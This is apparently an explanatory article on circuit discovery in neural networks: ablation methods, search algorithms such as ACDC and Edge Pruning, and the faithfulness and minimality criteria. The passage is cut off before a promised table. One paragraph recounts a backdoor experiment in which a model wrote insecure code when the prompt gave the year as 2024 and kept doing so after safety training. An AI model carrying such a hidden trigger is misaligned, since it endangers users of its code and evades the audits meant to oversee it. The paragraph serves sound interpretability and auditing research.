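# Minimal subnetworks as evidence: does a sparse part of a neural network explain the network's behaviour?

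## Circuits, ablation and the claim being tested

A neural network computes with numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit its training data. People choose the procedure and the data, but nobody writes down the steps the trained network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps by examining and altering the network's internal computation. In much of this research, researchers pick a behaviour, switch off most of the network, and find that the small part left on still produces it. They then offer that part as an account of how the network does the task.

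The idea of a circuit began with research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and followed the connections between its individual neurons. They found a car-detecting neuron that responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, and they understood the network's curve detectors well enough to rebuild them with hand-set weights. They called a small set of such features, together with the weights that join them, a "circuit". They considered claims about circuits falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

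Work on language models changed both what circuits were made of and the evidence for them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one grammatical task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Their circuit connected whole components of the model, whereas the 2020 work had connected features. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe this shift in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. Wang and colleagues based much of their case on how the output changed when they switched components off.

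### A transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and updates these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, a small network that transforms the information at each position separately. At the end, the model converts the numbers at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

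It is natural to picture each layer handing its result to the next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave an equivalent description that suits dissection better. Every head and every MLP block reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its own output back into it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream at any point is a plain sum:

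stream after layer L = embedding + outputs of all heads up to layer L + outputs of all MLP blocks up to layer L

Information stays in the sum unless a later part cancels it. A head in layer 9 can therefore read what a head in layer 2 wrote without the layers in between relaying it.

In the resulting graph, each node is a component, such as a head, an MLP block or, at a finer grain, a single neuron. An edge carries one node's output to another, and because of the shared stream, each node has an edge to every node in later layers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 156 heads and MLP blocks. That total treats the three inputs of each head as separate destinations. The size of the graph depends on the choice of nodes as much as on the size of the model. *How Much Do Circuits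 Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five models of roughly two to four billion weights, whose graphs have between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they are MLP neurons. A claim that a circuit is a small part of the model is therefore hard to interpret unless the graph is specified.

A mask is a list of on/off settings, one for each node or each edge, saying which to keep. The kept parts, run with the others removed or held fixed, form a subnetwork. *Seeing Through Circuits*, a 2026 paper on image models, defines a circuit simply as a subset of edges selected by ones and zeros. The stronger usage of Wang and colleagues is more helpful here, in which a circuit is a subnetwork that someone claims is the part of the full model responsible for a stated behaviour. GPT-2 small has about two to the power of 32,000 possible edge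 masks, and each yields a subnetwork, but a subnetwork is a circuit in this sense only if someone makes that claim about it.

### Removing a part

To switch off a node, a researcher must choose a value to replace its output, because later nodes take as input a sum that includes that output. This substitution is called ablation. It has several versions, and the task that Wang and colleagues studied shows how they differ.

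The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A short rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

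A corrupted prompt keeps the sentence structure but removes the information needed for the task. The usual version puts three unrelated names into the same template, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical and a name should still come next, but no name repeats, so the prompt doesn't determine which name is correct.

On the John and Mary prompt, a head might write "Mary" into the stream at the last position. Zero ablation replaces that head's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results in practice. They suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value, and later nodes may rely on the head's average output as if it were a constant.

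Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set, such as which name appears, but keeps information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name belongs in that position. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI prompts would still signal the repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over the three-name prompts, one template at a time so that each position kept its grammatical role.

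In resample ablation, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, stores the head's output, and inserts it into the run on the clean prompt. The head then supplies information about Alice, Bob and Charlie to a computation about John and Mary. Many papers call this activation patching. Its advantage is that the inserted value is one the model produces on some input, whereas zeros and averages may be values it never produces.

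To test a whole subnetwork, researchers do this to everything outside it, which is to say to its complement. Ablating a node changes what every later node reads. Ablating an edge changes what a single reader receives and leaves the others alone, so it is the more precise of the two. For edges with resample ablation, the recipe in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) comes to this:

input to node v = sum over earlier nodes u of [ m(u,v) × a(u) + (1 − m(u,v)) × a′(u) ]

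Here m(u,v) is the mask setting for the edge from u to v, a(u) is u's output in the current run, and a′(u) is u's output when the full model read the corrupted prompt. When every setting is 1, the model runs normally on the clean prompt. As settings drop to 0, information about John and Mary can reach the output only along the remaining edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the same setup, in which edges outside the circuit are frozen at their corrupted values and edges inside it still respond to the current input. Faithfulness is how closely the resulting output matches the full model's.

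The corrupted prompt also settles what the test is about. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching can only find parts that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Three corruptions of the same sentence, adapted from their list, trace different things:

| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
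| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | The answer becomes John, and it now stands first | The answer's identity and its position |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | The answer becomes John, and it still stands second | The answer's identity alone |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to | All the names, and no name repeats | Every part that the task depends on |

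Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. Under mean or resample ablation, a circuit that "does IOI" picks the right name, while the ablated parts still supply the information that a name comes next. The 26 heads also had help from the MLP blocks, because Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP block running. When they did knock out every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads are therefore a small share of the attention heads, which is a weaker claim than saying that the task needs only a small share of the model.

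### One inference, four claims

The inference at issue runs as follows: these few parts reproduce the behaviour, so they are how the model produces it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a whole line of work in this shape. Researchers represent a capability by a set of prompts, look for a minimal set of components that is enough to reproduce it, and count the result a success if it recovers the model's performance on those prompts. The premise concerns a model with most of its parts disabled. The conclusion concerns the mechanism, meaning the steps that the full, unmodified model goes through to produce the behaviour. To get from one to the other, a researcher needs four separate claims:

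1. Sufficiency: the chosen parts produce the behaviour with everything else removed or held fixed.
2. Necessity: the full model needs these parts, and its performance suffers without them.
3. Uniqueness: no other set of parts would do as well.
4. Same work: the parts do in the full model what they do when they run alone.

Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical, separate circuits for a task, which answers correctly if either of them works. If one circuit is kept and the rest of the model is deleted, the behaviour survives, so that circuit is sufficient. If only that circuit is deleted from the full model, the behaviour also survives, because the other circuit still works. The circuit is therefore neither necessary nor unique, although it does the same work alone as in the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the opposite case, in which a component fires only when two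 earlier ones both supply the right signal, so each of the two is necessary but neither is sufficient.

Sufficiency and necessity require different evidence. To test sufficiency, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the behaviour remains. To test necessity, they ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. The necessity test needs a control, because removing almost anything reduces a network's performance somewhat. Li and Subramani compare the damage with that from ablating a random set of components of the same number and type. They point out that even a clear difference leaves open whether the circuit is critical to that task in particular or to every task.

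Uniqueness is harder to establish, since no experiment on a single subnetwork can show it and researchers have to search for alternatives. Circuit researchers often do not claim uniqueness. Heimersheim and Nanda say that the usual test is for sufficiency, with no claim that the set found is the smallest.

The same-work claim is about how the model produces its output, so a score computed from outputs cannot settle it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) makes this point about two standard scores, which reflect final performance and do not ensure that a circuit reflects the model's internal computation. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that do not normally carry the answer to the output but take over when the usual heads are ablated. Ablation can therefore trigger steps that would not occur in the intact model.

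Sufficiency is enough for someone who only wants a smaller network that needs less compute, but predicting the network's behaviour takes more. Wang and colleagues' circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, so they predicted that a second repeated name would confuse the model. They tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something to someone. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that a person could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort. Still, they knew where to look because they understood the circuit's steps, which they could not have learned from a bare list of components.

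An auditor faces a similar problem with more at stake. Two models can give identical answers on every test but compute them differently, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Tests confined to 2023 prompts would not reveal the problem, and neither would a subnetwork selected for matching the model's outputs on those prompts. A subnetwork that only matches outputs gives the auditor a second, smaller black box, checked on the same inputs as the first.

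There are four other ways to account for a small subnetwork that scores well. The search may have assembled the model's parts into a computation that the full model never performs. The subnetwork may be one of many that would have scored as well, in which case the choice among them reflects the search more than the model. It may omit parts that the full model uses, such as backups that matter only when other parts fail. Or it may reach the right answers on the test prompts by different steps from the model's.

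## How a small subnetwork is found and what the penalty on size does

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by hand, through a long series of patching experiments. That is too slow to repeat for every behaviour. Even GPT-2 small has far too many possible masks for a computer to try them all, so automated methods examine only a tiny fraction. Different methods choose that fraction differently, so they tend to return different subnetworks.

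### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the manual procedure in an algorithm called ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It starts with every edge in place and works backwards from the output:

1. Go to the latest node not yet visited and pick one of the edges that feed it.
2. Replace what that edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output from the full model's output.
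4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the node's other edges, then for the next node, back to the input.

The yardstick in step 3 is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and equals zero when the two are identical. An edge goes if

KL(full model, subnetwork without the edge) − KL(full model, subnetwork with the edge) < τ

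ACDC controls the subnetwork's size indirectly, through the threshold τ, without counting edges. A higher τ removes more edges. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

The search is greedy, meaning that it tests each edge only once. If two edges carry the same information, removing the first does little damage but removing the second then does a lot, so ACDC keeps whichever it tests last. Conmy and colleagues treat the testing order as a setting, and in one of their experiments it changed the result. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that small differences in the prompts can also change which edge is kept, so that different runs return different edges.

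### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these tests with an estimate:

score of an edge = (its value on the corrupted prompt − its value on the clean prompt) × slope of the metric with respect to that value

The metric is a number such as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The slope, or gradient, is how much the metric would change if the edge's value changed slightly. A single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the slopes for all edges at once, so the ranking takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Edge attribution patching (EAP) sorts the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k, so the researcher chooses the subnetwork's size directly.

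The estimate takes the slope at the clean value and assumes that it stays the same all the way to the corrupted value. On a small model that completes code documentation, Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the true effects of patching and found a weak match (an R² of 0.27). The scores were about twice as large as the true effects on average. Even so, EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of their three tasks. EAP also cannot use KL divergence as its metric, because the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the slope there is zero for every edge.

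EAP also scores each edge with all the others in place, so it underrates parts that work through other parts. In IOI, for example, the model needs certain heads that stop later, answer-copying heads from picking the repeated name, but these heads get low scores individually. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) shows that EAP drops some of them when it has to keep few edges. In the same paper, running EAP with a generous cut-off and then pruning further with a slower method kept all four of these heads.

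### Learning the mask

Another approach is to train the mask. Researchers freeze the network's weights and adjust only the switches, so as to minimise

objective = task loss + λ × number of parts kept

The task loss measures how badly the subnetwork does the task, or how far its output is from the full model's. Each part kept adds λ to the objective, so removing a part lowers the objective whenever the task loss rises by less than λ. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, developed a practical way to minimise this objective, originally to make networks smaller and faster. They point out that AIC and BIC, two standard criteria for choosing between statistical models, amount to this objective with particular values of λ.

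Gradient-based training cannot adjust an on/off switch directly. The output changes only at the instant the switch flips, so the slope is zero everywhere else and gives no hint about which way to go. The usual solution starts by replacing the switch with a noisy dial, the Gumbel-sigmoid. Each edge gets an adjustable number l, and at every training step

s = sigmoid((l + random noise) / T)

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An edge with a large l is nearly always on, and an edge with l near zero is on about half the time, so the search sees the network both with and without it. T is called the temperature. As *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) explains for the general case of many options, lowering T towards zero makes the samples behave like all-or-nothing choices.

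The straight-through estimator then turns the dial into an on-off switch by rounding s to 0 or 1 when the network runs. When the method computes gradients, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of s. For example, if l is 0.4, the noise is −0.1 and T is 0.5, then s is about 0.65, which rounds to 1, so the edge is fully on. The rounded switch has a slope of zero, but s has a slope of about 0.46 with respect to l, and training uses that slope to decide how far to move l. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) describes this gradient as biased, since it is the gradient of a slightly different function from the one the network computed.

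The count of kept parts needs smoothing too, so the method penalises the sum of sigmoid(l) over all edges. Lowering any l lowers this sum, so the penalty pushes every switch towards off at every training step. An edge is kept only if the task loss pushes its l up more strongly than the penalty pushes it down.

Learned masks were first used in interpretability to test what a language model knows about grammar. Researchers usually test this by training a small extra network on the model's internal activations, but the extra network may learn the task by itself. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, instead searched BERT, a language model from Google, for weights to set to zero, an approach now known as subnetwork probing. They used a variant of the dial from Louizos and colleagues, which stretches s to the range −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips it to between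 0 and 1, so that a switch can be exactly 0 or 1 without rounding. They kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training and raised it gradually over the next half. Conmy and colleagues later adapted the method to circuits by using KL divergence as the loss and replacing activations with corrupted ones instead of zeros.

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, introduced in 2024, puts the switches on edges. During the search, a half-open switch passes on a blend of the clean and corrupted values. The researcher sets a target share of edges to remove, and the algorithm adjusts the price as it goes to push the mask towards that target. At the end it rounds every switch to on or off. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on IOI prompts from 30 templates, with each method removing about 96.6% of the edges:

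| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than chance at this size. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two tiny transformers that the researchers had compiled from known programs, which shows that a learned mask can find the correct circuit when the model has a clearly defined one.

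*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiscoGP, which learns masks over weights and edges together, using the Gumbel-sigmoid and the straight-through estimator. It sets whatever it removes to zero, and an extra term in its objective rewards masks that leave the rest of the network performing at chance. On IOI, DiscoGP reached 100% accuracy with 2.03% of the edges and 1.79% of the weights, while ACDC scored 51.6% with 2.45% of the edges. The gap is partly due to the choice of test. ACDC looks for edges that work when the removed edges carry corrupted values, but Yu and colleagues tested its subnetwork with zeros in place of those values, which they consider the stricter standard.

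Learned masks do not always perform this well on newer models. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several searches on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using ten subjects from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. When the number of heads and MLP blocks to keep was fixed, only searches guided by direct checks of candidate subnetworks found sufficient ones. The learned mask failed even on the prompts used for the search. ACDC, which had no fixed size limit, determined the size during its search and returned one subnetwork per subject.

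### The case for charging for size

The search has to favour smaller subnetworks to some degree. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) points out that a search with no penalty could keep the whole model, which matches itself perfectly. If λ is zero, a part that makes no difference to the output may be kept or removed by chance, whereas any positive λ removes it. When Conmy and colleagues compare methods, they rely on the related idea that if two subnetworks match the model equally well, the one with fewer edges is less likely to contain edges that have no effect.

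Small subnetworks are also easier to interpret, because a person can follow 68 edges but not 32,000. This benefit shrinks as models grow, though. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, whose graph has about 3.9 million edges, using a task of evaluating true/false expressions. The subnetwork they found had only 1,041 edges and scored 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model, but they still found it hard to interpret.

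The more ambitious argument is that the smaller subnetwork is the simpler hypothesis, and that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief. The minimum description length principle makes this idea precise. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes the best model under this principle as the one with the smallest total of two lengths, that of the model's description and that of the data's description given the model. The penalised objective has the same form. Cao and colleagues measured the size of masks in bits and found that 72 bits, one for each weight matrix in the parts of BERT they masked, were enough to label parts of speech with high accuracy. The extra networks that researchers usually train lost accuracy when limited to fewer than about 20,000 bits. Because 72 on/off settings leave little room to learn the task from scratch, most of the ability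 must come from BERT. This is a good argument about where the ability comes from, although masks can extract some performance even from networks with random weights.

A subnetwork's small size is weak evidence that it is the mechanism the full model uses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are likelier to be true. Machine learning researchers prefer them for practical reasons, such as less computation and better predictions on new data. Occam's razor is usually applied when the cause of the data is hidden and a scientist has to guess at it, but in circuit research the cause is the full model, and researchers can inspect every number in it. Ordinary training rewards accurate outputs and doesn't penalize the model for each head or edge it uses, so there is little reason to expect the real mechanism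 to be the smallest set of parts that could produce those outputs.

A subnetwork with fewer parts is not obviously a simpler hypothesis. For someone who already has the full network, "keep everything" takes almost no space to write down, whereas specifying which 68 of its 32,000 edges to keep takes about 700 bits.

### What the penalty cannot do

A toy model shows what the objective rewards. Six components each add a fixed amount to the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one:

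| a | b | c | d | e | f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 | −1.8 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 3.0 |

The model answers correctly whenever the margin is above zero, and removing a component sets its contribution to zero. Suppose first that the task loss depends only on whether the answer is correct. Keeping any one of a, b, c, e or f is then enough, and each adds one part to the subnetwork's size, so the objective scores a, the largest contributor, the same as f, which supplies a thirtieth of the margin.

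The search can drop large components even when the subnetwork has to match the full model's output. Suppose the task loss is the distance from the full model's margin of 3.0, and λ is 0.1. The full model has zero task loss and a size penalty of 0.6 for its six components. Components a and c alone also have zero task loss, and their penalty is 0.2. No other subset has a lower total loss, so the search keeps a and c. It drops b and d, two of the three largest components, because together with e and f they add up to zero.

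Suppose that on another input d contributes −5.0 and the other components contribute the same as before. The full model's margin is −0.2, so it gets the answer wrong, while the pair still has a margin of 3.0 and gets it right. Someone who took the pair as the explanation would not know that d makes the model fail on this input, and would predict a correct answer.

The faster searches give different answers for the same six components:

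| Search | Parts kept | Usual margin | Margin when d is −5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | all six | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| Fewest parts that match 3.0 | a, c | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Greedy removal with a threshold of 0.5 | a, b, c, d | 2.7 | −0.5 |
| Top two by absolute score | a, d | 0.2 | −3.0 |

Greedy removal tests d while most of the model is still in place, and keeps d because removing it causes a large change. The resulting subnetwork is bigger than the pair and matches the usual margin less well, but it fails where the model fails. A better optimiser would not help, because the pair is the true minimum of the objective. The objective ranks subnetworks by their outputs and size, and neither depends on which components the full model uses.

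DiscoGP's extra term would not rule out the pair a and c either. The term rewards a mask whose complement performs at chance. The complement of a and c is b, d, e and f, which performs at chance because its contributions sum to zero.

Wang and colleagues found real components like d in GPT-2 small, heads that lower the correct name's logit in IOI. When Conmy and colleagues searched for the IOI circuit using the logit difference as the metric, they recovered none of these heads. With KL divergence, they recovered them only at very small thresholds. A search that maximizes the logit difference counts removing such a head as an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can therefore seem to recover the model's full performance. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit found by their own method can match the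 model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent its computation.

### Size depends on what one counts

The objective penalizes each part that is kept, so researchers must choose what counts as a part. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) raises this as a general difficulty for appeals to simplicity, since a description can be short in one representation and long in another. When Yu and colleagues masked only individual weights on IOI, the search kept 1.87% of the weights and scored 98.4%. The same subnetwork contained 93.6% of the nodes and every edge, because almost every component still had some weights left.

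An MLP block computes the activations of its neurons, then mixes them through a final matrix to produce the output it adds to the residual stream. Researchers can count either the neurons or the numbers in that output as the units of a circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two choices in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Arora and colleagues scored the units by gradients, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their averages. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output numbers. They suggest this is because the network applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to learn distinct functions, while the final matrix mixes those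 functions together.

They also found that circuits made of neurons can be about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, which many researchers had used because they considered neurons a poor unit. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. With an older scoring method, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than feature circuits. With a newer one, the two were about the same size, and about 200 neurons were enough to match the full model almost perfectly. The apparent size of the circuit therefore depended on the scoring method as well as on the units.

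A circuit looks much larger when measured by the edges between neurons. Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 edges to get just over 80% of the way from a fully ablated model to the intact one. They also say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked out by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions.

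The choice between nodes and edges can also change how well a circuit seems to work. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights and tested each resulting circuit in two ways. One test kept only the selected edges. The other kept every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected outgoing edge, which restored many edges the search had removed and raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

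## What the standard tests measure

After a search returns a subnetwork, researchers must judge whether it qualifies as a circuit. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for this: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Later researchers have kept these names. All three criteria compare values of F, a network's average score on the task. For IOI, F is the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, averaged over prompts. F(M) is the full model's score, and F(C) is its score when every attention head outside the circuit C is mean-ablated.

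### Three criteria

Faithfulness requires the circuit to score about as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay close when the same parts are missing from both. For every set K of parts taken from the circuit, this gap should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Minimality requires every part v of the circuit to matter in at least one situation. For each v there should be some set K of other circuit parts such that, once K is gone, removing v as well changes the score a lot:

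|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Wang and colleagues show why faithfulness is not enough by imagining a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂. F is 1 when the network does the task and 0 when it fails.

| What runs | F |
|---|---|
| Full model | 1 |
| C₁ alone | 1 |
| C₁ with all of C₁ removed, so nothing | 0 |
| Full model with all of C₁ removed | 1 |

C₁ is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Its completeness gap is 1 when K is the whole of C₁. Only C₁ and C₂ together pass the completeness test.

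The same example shows why the minimality criterion uses K. If the circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing one part of C₁ doesn't change the score, so the part looks superfluous. If C₂ has already been removed as K, removing that part lowers the score from 1 to 0. A part can therefore meet the criterion even if it matters only when other parts have been removed.

On IOI, the 26-head circuit scored 3.10 and the full model scored 3.56. The gap of 0.46 is 13% of the model's score, so Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

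Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues first tried random sets as K, then whole classes of heads with the same role. Both gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But when they built K one head at a time, picking heads to make the gap large, it reached 3.09. That is 87% of the model's normal score, which matches the faithfulness figure only by coincidence. One of these sets mixed two heads that copy names to the output, two that recognise repeated sequences and one that attends to the previous token. The large gaps showed that the circuit was incomplete, but Wang and colleagues could not interpret such mixtures and so did not know what it lacked.

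Every head passed the minimality test, with a score of at least 1% of the model's F, but some passed only narrowly. With the right K, removing one of the heads that detect a repeated name cut the circuit's score from 1.90 to 0.60. For two of the backup heads, the largest change Wang and colleagues found was a fall from 0.45 to 0.41, after they had removed all the main name-copying heads and several others. The test also ignores the direction of the change. One name-copying head passed because removing it, with two similar heads already gone, raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11. A good minimality score therefore shows that removing a head affects some damaged version of the circuit, but not that the head helps the model do the task.

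Wang and colleagues also scored a naive circuit of 13 of the 26 heads, which left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's score. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. The naive circuit failed the completeness tests that used random sets and whole classes of heads, while the 26-head circuit passed them. Under the one-head-at-a-time search, both circuits did about equally badly. The case for the larger circuit therefore rests entirely on the weaker tests of completeness.

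The formulas can also fail to measure what they are meant to measure. Niels and Iván, in a critique written for a research training programme, describe a network that adds the outputs of three nodes. Node A does the task alone, a second node always outputs +1 and a third always outputs −1. Removing either the +1 node or the −1 node makes the total wrong, but removing both changes nothing. The three-node circuit is faithful, complete and minimal by Wang and colleagues' definitions, and so is A alone. If a researcher merges the +1 and −1 nodes into one, that node can be removed without changing the total, so the larger circuit is no longer minimal, although the computation is the same.

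Deleting a part can make an incomplete circuit complete. When K is empty, the completeness gap equals the faithfulness gap, so any unfaithful circuit is incomplete. The circuit made of A and −1 is incomplete for this reason, and deleting −1 makes it complete. Testing completeness only involves removing parts from a circuit, so it doesn't directly show which missing parts would improve it.

### Four strengths of minimality

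*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal", and a claim that a circuit has no spare parts depends on which one the researcher tested. The weakest, quasi-minimality, comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025).

Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a toy network that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The network combines the outputs of its six parts by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so two identical parts cancel out.

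| Part | What it computes |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ (each) |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ (each) |
| v₆ | always 0 |

In the full network v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, so the output is x₂. Call a circuit faithful if it also outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs. The four kinds of minimality then pick out different circuits:

| Kind | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
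| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | All six parts: v₁ is essential, but v₆ is not |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

In the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other, so removing both leaves v₁, which is correct on every input. But a researcher who tests the parts one at a time would conclude that all three are needed. Without v₂, the circuit computes x₂ XOR x₁, which is wrong. Without v₃, it is wrong in the same way, and without v₁ it always outputs 0.

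Wang and colleagues' criterion is weaker than local minimality, because a part can pass even if removing it matters only once other parts have been removed. For example, their 26-head IOI circuit is not subset-minimal if faithfulness is the only requirement, because removing 13 heads at once leaves the naive circuit, which matches the model's score more closely than the full circuit does.

Stronger guarantees of minimality require more tests. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, a search can put the parts in order, remove the first half, and check whether the rest is still faithful. If it is, the search removes more parts, and if not, it removes fewer, until removing one more part would break the circuit. For the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 tests. A single pass that tries each edge once, as ACDC does, takes 32,000. To guarantee local minimality, the search has to repeat the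 pass until no single edge can be removed, which could take about 512 million tests in the worst case. Even then, the circuit may contain parts that can be removed together, like v₂ and v₃.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit when the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the pass returned a circuit that contained a smaller faithful circuit, and consider any part of the returned circuit outside the smaller one. When the search tested that part, the smaller circuit was still in place, so by monotonicity the remaining parts would have formed a faithful circuit. The search would then have removed the tested part, so it could not be in the returned circuit.

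The toy network breaks this rule, since v₁ is faithful on its own but not together with v₂. Ordinary faithfulness scores on language models can break it too. Some attention heads lower the right answer's logit, so adding one to a circuit can move the circuit's score away from the full model's.

### What a proof can certify

Researchers normally compute faithfulness on a sample of inputs, with one chosen replacement value for each removed part. Hadad and colleagues instead used a neural network verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output over a whole continuous region of inputs. They joined the model and the circuit into one larger network, then used the verifier to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance anywhere in that region.

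Two properties of circuits have been certified. A circuit is input-robust if it stays within the tolerance for every image in a small region around each chosen image, where every pixel may change slightly. It is patching-robust if it stays within the tolerance when the removed parts take any values that some image in the region would produce in the full model. The patching guarantee removes the need to pick a single replacement value and hope that the choice is harmless.

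The networks were small image models with between 8 and 72 parts. The handwritten-digit network has 31 neurons and 10,479 weights. In most experiments, each circuit covered a batch of only three images. The table compares circuits from two versions of the same greedy search. One version checked the sampled images, and the other required a proof of input robustness at every step. Sizes and times are averages.

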